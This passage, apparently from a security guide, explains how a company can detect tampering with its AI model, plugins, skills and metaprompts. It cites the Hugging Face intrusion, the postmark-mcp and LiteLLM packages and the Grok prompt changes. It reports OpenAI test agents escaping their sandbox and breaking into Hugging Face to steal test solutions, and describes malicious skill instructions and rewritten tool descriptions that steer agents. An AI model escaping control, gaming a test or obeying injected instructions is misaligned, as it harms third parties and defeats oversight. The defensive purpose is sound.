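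No supplier can prove by testing alone that a model has no backdoor, and the company shouldn't accept a certificate that claims such proof. Comparing the model with its baseline would still reveal the added calculation if the model the company originally approved had no backdoor.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest an approach called AI control for models that were suspect from the start. Because nobody may ever be certain of a system's integrity, the approach concentrates on detecting and blocking harmful behaviour as it happens. In the example company, a payment plugin could reject any account number that isn't in the approved list of suppliers. This rule works even if nobody discovers why the model asked for the payment.

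### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to find out whether intruders had altered anything its users rely on. The intruders were AI agents from the same OpenAI tests in which one agent substituted the container image. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the tests measured how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped from the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to get them.

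The intruders gained enough access to do serious damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of the production machines that process datasets, took control of parts of the wider system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained permission to write to Hugging Face's source code, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

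Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform), and describes the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean". Hugging Face's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. OpenAI's July statement confirms that its models took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, but doesn't address whether they altered any hosted model or dataset.

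Hugging Face compared its published container images and packages with the expected digests (hashes), and they matched. noze also reports that a review of the source code found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes, and that the agents had read an internal database but not written to it.

The finding about models and datasets seems to depend mainly on reconstructing what the agents did. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and matched them with the platform's own records. Much of the material was encrypted, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the investigators recovered after working out the key. Neither the disclosure of 16 July nor noze's summary mentions comparing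 the hosted models and datasets with earlier hashes.

A reconstruction like this is good evidence, especially because the agents had a narrow aim and no obvious reason to poison anybody's model. But it covers only the actions the investigators could recover, whereas a matching hash would show that a file is unchanged whatever happened to the logs. Dubach calls the findings bounded in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and points out that "no unauthorized package shipped" doesn't mean the agents had no write access.

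According to OpenAI's later technical report, on 13 July the agents modified one of Hugging Face's private source repositories, opened a draft request to merge the change, and set off an automated workflow that contacted an outside address. The request was closed, the branch was deleted, and nothing reached a release. This is hard to reconcile with a finding of no unauthorised commits or branches, unless Hugging Face counted only changes that remained or that reached its products.

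The agents also published a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's machines, used another public dataset to pass commands back and forth, and put encrypted pieces of a private archive in a third. So "no tampering with public datasets" can only mean that they left alone the content that other people rely on. They had also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Those users have the most reason to check their own models and datasets.

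Both companies had an interest in how the incident was described. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what its models had done on both networks. No independent forensic report on Hugging Face's findings had appeared when noze wrote its summary.

Customers could check some models themselves. If the example company had downloaded its model and recorded the hashes before 9 July, when the agents' recorded activity began, it could download the same version again and compare the hashes. A match would show that this model was unchanged, but not whether other models on the platform had been changed.

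## Checking the code of agents, skills and plugins

A reviewer can usually read an unexplained change in a plugin and work out what it does, which is rarely possible with a change to a model's weights. But people outside the example company wrote most of the code its assistant runs, and they can release a new version at any time. Some of that code is also written in plain English, which tools for checking programs tend to ignore.

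### Agents, skills and tool servers

An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses again. Plugins, tool servers and skills each supply some of the possible actions.

A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When the agent connects, the server sends the name and a plain-language description of each tool, which the model uses to decide which tool to use and how.

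A skill is a folder that contains a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and often scripts. Once a user copies the folder into place, the agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with whatever access it already has to files, passwords and the network.

A skill can do harm without containing a harmful program. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 157 malicious skills with 632 security flaws and found that 84% of the flaws were in SKILL.md and under 9% were in program code. Some of those flaws were commands for the agent to run, but others were only requests. One email skill contained instructions to blind-copy messages to the attacker without asking the user's permission or mentioning it in conversation. A person who read those instructions would probably delete the skill, but an agent may follow them. Another skill redirected every call meant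 for the user's approved model to a server the attacker controlled, in effect replacing the model without changing any weights file.

The company also has its own code, which rarely appears on a list of plugins. This includes the scripts that prepare data, the filter that rejects bad records, the training program, and the deployment scripts that install everything on the live servers. Even tiny edits to this code matter. If the filter rejects any record with a suspicion score above 0.5, changing that number to 0.95 could let most of the poisoned records through, and the filter would still run every night without an error.

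OWASP adds that data-processing libraries and training frameworks run inside the development environment, where a malicious one could reach the training data or the model's parameters. The training program should therefore log the exact version of every script and library it used, so the monitor can trace each set of weights to reviewed code.

### How common malicious skills are

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They used software to search the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords or downloading and running a script, and a language model helped judge the written instructions. This flagged 4,287 skills. The researchers ran each of these for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that showed warning signs and confirmed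 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One publisher had published 85 of the malicious skills, each impersonating a different brand. The registries have since removed all 157.

The true share of malicious skills is probably higher. The researchers also examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that the software had flagged but the tests had not confirmed. About 2% were real attacks that needed more than one session to appear, which suggests roughly 80 more in the whole group and would bring the malicious share to about 0.24%. Another 93% contained triggers that had not gone off within a minute. If all of those were malicious, the share would be about 4%, but the study doesn't establish what the triggers would have done. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills that the first scan had passed.

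In a newer study, *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a much larger share. They scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces between 28 July and 25 August 2026, and judged 5.4% of them malicious or suspicious. They ran nearly every listing, whether or not it had looked suspicious beforehand. However, they flagged listings that a language model scored above a threshold, and they don't report how many of those turned out to be malicious. Some of the researchers work for Metano Labs, which builds the scanner. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly published as tools for attacking computers.

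*SkillsMetric* (2026) had the same problem. Its scanner flagged 1.75% of 138,133 skills, and the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools. The 0.16% and 5.4% figures can therefore hardly be treated as estimates of the same quantity. A skill that a company installs from a marketplace is probably not malicious, and most alarms from a pattern scanner are probably false.

What a benign skill could do if somebody altered it matters more for monthly monitoring. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half the listings could run commands on the user's computer, 13% could read credentials, and 397 could both read credentials and send data over the network.

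### Comparing code with the approved version

Pinning versions is the easiest protection. A pinned dependency specifies one exact version of a package, ideally with its hash, so the installer can't fetch a newer one. Of the 2,871 listings in the Pandey study that declared any dependency, 2,830 left at least one unpinned. The company also has to pin the packages that its packages depend on, because an attacker can use any of them. However, a pinned package also misses security fixes until somebody approves the update.

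Next, the monitor compares the code on the live servers with the source that a reviewer approved. For a skill, the comparison should cover every file in the folder. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that rewrites the agent's configuration, although no skill file refers to the script. Their test runs never started it, and a reviewer who followed only the instructions would never have opened it.

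The monitor should also list new dependencies and permissions. A skill author's declaration of the tools the skill uses is a poor baseline, because it removes confirmation prompts without restricting what the skill can reach. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable headers declared anything, and 59% of those left out something the skill could do. The company is better off working out the permissions from the code and comparing them with the written list of permitted actions that Microsoft recommends for each plugin.

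An agent's permissions also combine across skills and plugins. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls some of the text an agent reads could get it to send data out by using several skills in sequence, without modifying any of the skills. Most scanners examine skills one at a time. If one plugin can read contracts and a new one can post to a website, the person reviewing the new plugin needs to consider what the two can do together.

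Tool descriptions need a separate comparison with their approved text, because the operator of a remote tool server can rewrite them without changing any file at the company. Suppose the approved description reads "Looks up an order by its number", and the operator adds an instruction to include the customer's bank details in the notes field. The model may then send bank details with every lookup.

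The monitor can save each tool's name, description and input fields at approval and later check whether they have changed. OWASP also recommends validating tool interfaces both when engineers first connect them and while the system runs. A dishonest tool operator could send the old description to the monitor and a new one to the assistant, so it is safer to check the descriptions that the assistant's own software receives and logs.

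The monitor checks which network addresses each plugin contacts. A plugin that looks up orders needs to contact only the order system, so a firewall can block every other address and report any attempt to reach one.

Scanners are useful before approval, but a change of verdict is weak evidence that a skill has changed. When Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 scans, only 84% gave the same verdict. Comparing hashes shows whether anything changed, and the scanner can then help assess the change.

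It also helps to combine methods. In the same study, reading the files flagged 303 listings as threats and running them flagged 44, with only 11 flagged by both. Running a skill once tests only part of what it can do. Half the listings appeared able to run commands, but only about one in twelve did so during its test.

### One tampered plugin in the example system

Suppose one of the assistant's twelve plugins sends email. The company approved version 3.1 in April and recorded its hash, its 14 dependencies, its tool descriptions and the one address it contacts, which belongs to the company's mail service. But somebody made a small mistake and set the deployment script to install "version 3.1 or later".

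1. On 3 May, a thief who has stolen the supplier's publishing password uploads version 3.2 to a public package registry. It has one new dependency, which sends a copy of every email to an outside address.
2. On 5 May, the company restarts its server for an unrelated reason, and the installer fetches version 3.2.
3. Twenty minutes later, a member of staff asks the assistant to email a customer. The plugin tries to contact the outside address, and the firewall blocks it and raises an alert.
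4. The monitor hashes the installed plugin, which no longer matches the manifest, and finds no change record. The change therefore counts as suspicious manipulation.
5. The monitor then looks at what changed. The plugin has 15 dependencies instead of 14, and the supplier's source repository contains no version 3.2.

The network check fires first because it runs all the time. Without it, the hash comparison would reveal the change at the next monthly check. If that check was on 31 May, the attacker would have had 26 days of email. If the script had pinned version 3.1, the bad version would never have arrived.

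A slightly different attack would set off a different check, or none.

| How the change arrives | What should catch it |
|---|---|
| Automatic update that contacts a new address | Network check, at the first email |
| Automatic update that adds a hidden recipient and uses the usual mail service | Hash comparison, at the next monthly check |
| An engineer approves version 3.2 as a routine update | Comparison with the supplier's source before approval; afterwards the hash matches |
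| The operator of a remote tool server rewrites a description | Comparison of tool descriptions; no file has changed |

The third row is probably the most dangerous in practice, because approving updates is dull and nearly all of them are harmless. A supplier's signature adds little assurance if the thief can sign too.

### The postmark-mcp package

The hidden recipient in the table has a real precedent involving Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software. The Hacker News (2025) reports that on 15 September 2025 a developer uploaded a copy of Postmark's tool server to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, under the name postmark-mcp. On 17 September he released version 1.0.16, which added one line that blind-copied every email to his own address.

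The security company Koi found the line after its automated monitoring flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the bad version appeared. The developer deleted the package from npm when Koi contacted him, but this did not remove copies already installed.

Nobody has counted the stolen emails, but Koi guessed that there were 3,000 to 15,000 a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each of those 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also says the tool earned people's trust over months before it turned malicious, but it was uploaded only two days before the malicious version.

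Postmark states that it had not published its server on npm before the incident, so a customer who checked the official documentation before installing the package could have discovered it was an imitation. Comparing the package with Postmark's own source each month would also have shown the added line. A list of network addresses might have shown nothing, because the extra copies presumably left through Postmark's own service like any other email. The recipients in the mail log were what needed checking, and Koi advises affected users to search that log.

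### The LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is a library that lets an application use models from many suppliers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), somebody uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, on 24 March 2026. They were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes, until PyPI quarantined them, but the maintainers warn that anyone who installed or upgraded the library before 16:00 may be affected. According to a later account from LiteLLM (2026), the malicious packages had been permanently removed from PyPI by then.

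The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looks official but isn't. Installing the second version, 1.82.8, was enough to trigger the theft, whereas an application had to load version 1.82.7 first (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that an MCP plugin in an engineer's code editor had pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which led the engineer to investigate. Without the bug, the theft might have continued unnoticed. FutureSearch reports minimal damage to itself and no leak of user data. The maintainers' update does not give the number of victims.

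Several of the checks would have worked here. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it pins its dependencies. The malicious code sent data to a new address, and GitHub, where the maintainers keep their source, had no release matching version 1.82.8. The maintainers later cleared their earlier work the same way, by comparing 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images with the source code. However, a monthly comparison would have found nothing at a company that installed the bad version and replaced it the same week (see "Whether once a month is often enough").

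The maintainers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a tool that scanned their code for security problems during the build process. Scanners and build tools therefore belong on the company's list of code to check.

### The Amazon Q extension

Comparing a release with its source code won't reveal tampering if the attacker has changed the source. In July 2025, somebody used an access token to put malicious code into the public repository of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. Amazon's cloud division explains that version 1.84.0 then included the code automatically (AWS, 2025). A monitor who compared that version with the repository would have found no difference.

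According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran whenever a user opened the extension and was meant to call the assistant's command-line tool. A syntax error made the call fail, so AWS found no changes to customers' systems. Security researchers reported the problem, and AWS revoked the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. AWS's notices don't establish how long the bad version was available.

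AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), dated 23 July, describes an attempted modification that did not affect end users, but AWS's later, fuller account confirms that the extension shipped with the malicious code. A customer who read only the earlier notice could reasonably have concluded that there was nothing to remove.

To catch this kind of attack, the release process has to check that someone other than the author reviewed every change since the last version, and block the release if any change lacks that review. An outside customer can't easily run that check, but it can wait a few days before adopting a new version. Waiting gives other people time to find the problem, though it also delays urgent security fixes.

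### Fake prerequisites and lookalike names

Early in 2026, attackers uploaded large numbers of malicious skills to ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent system. *Technical Report* (2026) describes 76 that its researchers confirmed by hand, while *Scan Before You Install* cites an analysis that counted 1,184 malicious packages in one campaign, ClawHavoc. The researchers who confirmed the 76 had no time to review every skill their scanner flagged, and they expected their count to be out of date by publication.

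*MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Of these, 607 offered a harmless-looking task but required the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A monitor who checks only the files in the skill's folder could miss the malware, so the review has to trace every install instruction and treat whatever it installs as a new dependency.

Checking that a dependency exists isn't enough, because an attacker can register a lookalike. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records a package from June 2026 that was named mcp-server-postgres to imitate an official database tool. Its installation script sent information about the user's computer to an outside server. The approved list should therefore give each package's publisher and hash as well as its name. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents under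 test had published malicious packages, so the publisher may not be a person.

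## Checking metaprompts and other configurations

The example company's six metaprompts are short enough for a reviewer to read every difference. Finding everything that reaches the model is harder, because much of it isn't in files.

### Settings that shape behaviour

| Setting | What it controls | A hostile change |
|---|---|---|
| Metaprompt | The standing instructions | Weaken a rule about payments |
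| Prompt template | How the software combines the metaprompt, retrieved documents and the question | Remove the line that tells the model to treat documents as information and not as orders |
| Filter threshold | How suspicious an answer must look before the software blocks it | Raise the threshold until the filter blocks almost nothing |
| Tool permissions | What each plugin may do, and when a person must confirm | Switch off confirmation for payments |
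| Model routing | Which model answers which request | Send questions about contracts to an outside server |
| Retrieval settings | Which documents the search may return | Add the personnel folder |
| Sampling settings | How randomly the software picks among likely next tokens | Make refusals less consistent |

Changing a sampling setting can make a model less likely to refuse a request, although these settings look the most harmless. The main one, temperature, changes the probabilities of possible next tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose someone asks for a colleague's salary, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives a 90% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 10% to a word that begins an answer. If somebody changes that one digit to 2, the software takes the square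 root of each probability before rescaling. The odds in favour of refusing fall from nine to one to three to one, and the chance of the wrong opening rises from 10% to 25%.

### One changed sentence

The finance department's metaprompt might read like this:

> You are the finance department's assistant. Answer from the documents supplied with each question.
> Never give one employee's salary to another.
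> Change a supplier's bank details only after the payments team has confirmed them by telephone.
> If you are unsure whether a request is allowed, refuse it.

Now somebody edits the third instruction to say "only after the payments team or the supplier has confirmed them by telephone". A fraudster who poses as the supplier can then confirm his own bank details. The edit adds three words, and a hurried reviewer could easily assume it was made for convenience.

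A rule can also stop working without any change to its wording. If somebody adds "Everyone in this department has clearance for personnel records", the sentence about salaries is still there, but the model may now treat disclosing them as permitted. The reviewer has to read each difference together with the rest of the metaprompt and ask what the assistant would now do that it used to refuse. The number of changed words is a poor measure of a change's effect, because turning the whole text into bullet points alters every line but probably doesn't affect what the assistant does.

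Some differences are hard to read. In February 2025, Willison described a post on X that he first thought was in a language such as Thai. It was an English instruction written in decorative characters, and Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, followed it. Software that displays differences should flag any character the company doesn't normally use.

As with any artefact, a metaprompt can match its approved version even if that version wasn't sensible. The Standard's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI seeks order to stop Grok* reports on a case brought by Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, over fake sexualised images of her. Her lawyers quote one Grok prompt that said not to help users who are clearly trying to commit crimes, and another that allowed adult sexual content without restrictions. xAI had not yet filed a response. If xAI approved both sentences, monitoring for unapproved changes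 would not flag them.

### Where companies keep metaprompts

Some companies keep each metaprompt in a file under version control, where a hash comparison works well. Others put it in the application's code, in a supplier's web console, or in a database that lets staff edit it on an administration page without a new release.

File monitoring is nearly useless for a database. Database software stores its rows in a few large files that change whenever anybody uses the assistant. A hash mismatch is therefore not evidence of manipulation, and administrators usually exclude these files from the check.

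A program with read-only access can copy every metaprompt directly from the database rows, write them as text in a fixed order and hash each one. It should also copy the value that determines which version is live, because an attacker could change that value to bring back an old metaprompt still in the database, without changing the hash of any metaprompt.

Some settings arrive from a supplier's server while the program runs. In July 2026 a researcher known as Cereblab found that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was uploading users' whole code repositories to cloud storage. The Russian-language report *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей* (2026) describes a test on a 12 GB repository in which the request to the model took about 192 KB and the upload reached 5.1 GB. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload. A few hours after Cereblab published the findings,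 xAI's server began sending the program two new settings, and the uploads stopped without a new version of the software.

xAI later published the tool's source code, in which remnants of the upload function remain but are disabled, according to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*. This remote change protected users. But a supplier could turn a function on in the same way, and a customer who hashed the installed program before and after would see no difference. The customer would have to record the settings that the program receives, as well as where it sends data and how much.

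### Comparing the prompt as sent

The most reliable place to compare a metaprompt is the point where it leaves for the model, because by then the software has combined every file, database row and template. The example company could route all requests through a gateway, a separate program that does the following:

1. Read the metaprompt, tool descriptions, model name and sampling settings in each outgoing request.
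2. Replace the parts that vary, such as the user's name and the date, with fixed labels.
3. Hash the result and log the hash.
4. Look for the hash on the approved list. If it isn't there, save the full text and alert the monitor.

With six metaprompts and fixed settings for each, a month of requests should produce six different hashes. A seventh means some staff got answers under instructions nobody approved. The log also shows when this happened and how many requests it affected, even if the attacker has since restored the old text. The gateway normally logs only hashes, so the log doesn't become a second store of confidential text.

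The parts of a metaprompt that vary need a separate check. Willison noted in December 2024 that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. If an attacker can write an instruction into such a field, the gateway will replace the instruction with a label and report a match. The same can happen with memory entries that the software copies into the metaprompt. The gateway can at least limit the length of a name and reject characters that don't belong in one. It can do nothing about instructions that the supplier of a hosted model adds after the request leaves the company.

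Asking the model to recite its metaprompt is an easier check, but the answer may be wrong. Willison discussed a screenshot that seemed to reveal the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, then xAI's most expensive model. He later added that the model might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt.

### Testing the safeguards

The monitor also needs to test whether the safeguards still work. For the rule on salaries, it might use twenty differently worded prompts asking what a colleague earns. A short list of prompts for each rule is a reasonable start, because losing a whole rule should cause a much larger change in the answers than the small shifts that take hundreds of prompts to detect (see "Checking models").

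These tests can pass even after someone has removed a rule from the metaprompt. For example, a model may refuse to discuss salaries because of its training, whether or not the metaprompt mentions them. To check for this, the company can delete one rule at a time from a test copy and run the requests again. If the answers stay the same, the requests don't test that rule, and only the text comparison will reveal its removal.

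Testers need to try other settings directly on a test account. They can submit text that the filter should block, attempt a payment without confirmation, and check which model answers a request about a contract.

### The Grok changes of February and May 2025

In February 2025, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" appeared in Grok's system prompt. Musk owns xAI, which had promoted Grok as truth-seeking. VentureBeat reports that a user known as Wyatt Walls revealed the instruction in screenshots. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, thinking it would help. xAI reversed the change after users complained.

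Babuschkin said the change happened because the employee hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. The more serious weakness is that one person could change the live prompt alone. Outsiders found the sentence because xAI did not hide its system prompts from users, so they were in effect doing the comparison that the company should have done itself.

A much more conspicuous change followed on 14 May 2025, when somebody altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's salary and a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits New York Times reporter Aric Toler with documenting the behaviour first. CNBC and Gizmodo then confirmed it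 independently.

The problem lasted several hours, and xAI restored the earlier prompt. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI called the change an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It admitted that somebody had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, but didn't say who or how. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI also didn't explain how that person had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first. xAI made three promises:

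- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

Both changes bypassed the authorised process and made Grok less reliable, so both count as suspicious manipulation. Detecting them would have required different tests. The May change affected answers to ordinary questions, and a few fixed prompts about baseball or television would probably have exposed it within minutes. The February change affected only searches that returned criticism of two men, so a behavioural check would have caught it only if it included a question about who spreads misinformation.

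Restoring the text also may not restore the behaviour. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder after xAI removed the February sentence. In tests that April, Grok no longer called them major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as fine-tuning. Changes in the search results might also explain the milder answers, and a monitor who looked only at the metaprompt couldn't tell which was the cause.

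### What xAI has kept up

Within two months of making these promises, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok bot and put a set of old instructions back into use. Grok began to produce antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's engineers traced the behaviour by removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. One of the sentences they blamed described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

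Willison found that this sentence had never appeared in the prompts that xAI published. Before xAI gave its explanation, he had read the published version and guessed that the cause was a different sentence, which allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them. He was misled because the public text differed from the text in use. A gateway that hashed each prompt as sent would have computed an unknown hash on the first request after the update.

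Nobody has suggested that the July update was an attack, and xAI may have reviewed the code. But extra review of prompt edits won't catch code changes that alter the prompt indirectly. Reviewers of such code changes should therefore see the finished prompt as it was before the change and as it would be after.

xAI did publish some later edits. Within days it posted prompt changes on GitHub to stop Grok from consulting Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison (2025) links to the exact lines. He recommended that xAI make the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, because the manual process was clearly not adequate.

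xAI seems to have since stopped publishing changes to its Grok prompts. In late September 2026, its GitHub page listed the prompt collection as last updated on 18 November 2025, although xAI had updated several of its other projects that summer. In the meantime, it had released new products, including Grok 4.6. It is possible, but less likely, that the prompts stayed the same for those ten months.

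The risk management framework that xAI (2025) issued in December treats system prompts as a safeguard, used to enforce refusals and to instruct models not to deceive users. It lists information xAI may publish about its adherence to the framework, benchmark results, internal use of AI and employee surveys, but the list doesn't include prompts. xAI also says that it monitors Grok's public replies and responds rapidly to problems, which fits the third promise, but it gives no response times. Outsiders can't check the second promise, that an employee can no longer change the prompt alone.

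A published prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the supplier of Grok, or of any other hosted model, is running today. Saving each published version is still worthwhile, because customers can then ask the supplier about specific changes.

### McKinsey's Lilli platform

The consulting firm McKinsey built an internal AI assistant, Lilli, for its staff of more than 43,000. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security company CodeWall describes how it used an autonomous AI agent to attack Lilli on 28 February 2026, without a password. CodeWall claims that the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours.

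The agent reportedly found public documentation for over 200 endpoints, the addresses where software can send requests to Lilli. Of these, 22 did not require a login, and one saved users' search queries to the database. Its code handled the content of each query safely but pasted the names of the data fields directly into a database command. An attacker could therefore put part of a command in place of a field name, and the database would run it. This is an unusual form of SQL injection, an attack that dates from the 1990s. The agent made 15 attempts, learning more about the command from each error message, until it received live data.

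CodeWall says that the database held 46.5 million chat messages and Lilli's system prompts. The agent found 95 sets of prompts and model settings, covering 12 types of model. CodeWall argues that an attacker with write access could have rewritten the prompts with a single command, to remove a safeguard or to make Lilli put confidential information into its answers. CodeWall doesn't claim to have altered any of them, and describes all its testing as verification only.

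CodeWall notified McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, a McKinsey spokesperson said that an outside firm had investigated and found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

That response is about confidentiality and leaves open whether anybody changed a prompt in the more than two years Lilli had been running. The investigators could have checked by comparing the live prompts with approved copies, if McKinsey had kept any.

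CodeWall's evidence is incomplete. Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, thinks the flaw was probably real, and McKinsey's quick repair supports this. But CodeWall published no screenshots and none of the requests its agent sent. Kiledjian complains that CodeWall doesn't clearly separate what its agent could have reached from what it read or copied. He also doubts the two-hour figure, because extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow. CodeWall sells automated attack testing and ends its account by inviting customers to get in touch.

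The claim about write access calls for the same caution. A flaw in the command that saves a search query doesn't automatically let an attacker rewrite a different table. The outcome depends on whether the database accepts a second command in the same request and on what the application's account is allowed to change. CodeWall doesn't publish either detail.

D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that if a company stores prompts, routing rules and retrieval settings as ordinary database rows, anyone who can write to the database can change how the model behaves without releasing any code. He recommends that companies audit which of these settings they store this way.

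### Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, since whether a change leaves a trail depends on how the company has set up its logging and version history. Common database systems can record a change in several ways.

| Record | What it could show | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | The time, the database account and the command | An administrator often has to switch it on |
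| Trigger, a small program that runs inside the database whenever a row changes | The old and new text | An attacker with enough permissions can disable it |
| Transaction log, which the database uses to recover from crashes | The changed row | The software may overwrite it within days |
| Backups | The text at the time of each backup | They miss a change that somebody reverses in between |
| Web server log | The time and origin of the request | It often omits the body of the request, where an injected command may be |

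CodeWall's claim is wrong as a general statement. It might have been true of Lilli, depending on which records McKinsey kept, but neither company has published that information. CodeWall is right that such a change needs no new file or deployment, so the usual file monitoring would miss it.

After an SQL injection, an audit log also records the application's account rather than the attacker's identity, because the database runs the injected command under that account. If staff also edit metaprompts through the application, their approved edits appear under the same account.

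The example company can fix this by giving the assistant's account read-only access to metaprompts and creating a separate account for approved edits. The database will then reject an injected command that tries to rewrite a metaprompt, and it can log the refusal. The company should send each audit log entry to another machine as the database writes it, so that an attacker who takes over the database can't erase the entries already sent.

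Matching writes to change records is then quick because very few writes modify the table of metaprompts, even though the database may record thousands of writes a day as staff use the assistant. If the company approved three edits this month and the log shows four, the monitor has one write to investigate.

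## Whether once a month is often enough

An audit log records a change to a metaprompt whenever it happens. A comparison with the baseline shows only the metaprompt's state at the time of the check, so whether it detects a change depends on how often it runs and how long the change lasts.

### The chance of catching a short change

Suppose checks run every T days, and somebody makes a change and reverses it d days later. If the change starts at a random time, s days after the last check, then s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The next check comes T − s days after the change starts, and finds it only if d is at least T − s. When d is shorter than T, this happens only if the change starts in the last d days before a check, which is a fraction d/T of the possible starting times. When d is T or longer, a check always comes while the change is in place. The chance of catching the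 change is therefore

P = min(1, d/T)

A change that nobody reverses is always caught, after a wait of anything from 0 to T days, or T/2 on average.

| How long the change lasts | Check every 30 days | Check every 7 days | Check every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours | 0.4% | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| 16 hours, like Grok's July 2025 update | 2.2% | 9.5% | 67% |
| Two days | 6.7% | 29% | 100% |
| Ten days | 33% | 100% | 100% |
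| Permanent (average wait) | 15 days | 3.5 days | 12 hours |

A monthly comparison almost always misses a change that lasts only a few hours. A daily comparison is 30 times as likely to catch one, but it still misses seven out of eight changes that last three hours.

The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't know the schedule. If the check always runs on the first of the month, an insider can make a change that afternoon, reverse it 29 days later and never be caught. The company can reduce this risk by running each check at a secret, random moment within its 30-day period. The 29-day change then has between a 73% and a 97% chance of being caught, depending on how the 29 days are split between periods. But a permanent change can now go unchecked for almost 60 days, because one check may come at the start of its period and the next at the end. The average time until the next check rises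 from 15 days to 17.5.

Random timing also helps catch a change that an attacker makes repeatedly. If the attacker changes a setting at 2 a.m. every night and restores it at 5 a.m., a check at 9 a.m. will never catch it, even if it runs every day. A check at a random time of day has a one in eight chance of catching it, and monthly checks at random times have an 80% chance of catching it at least once in a year.

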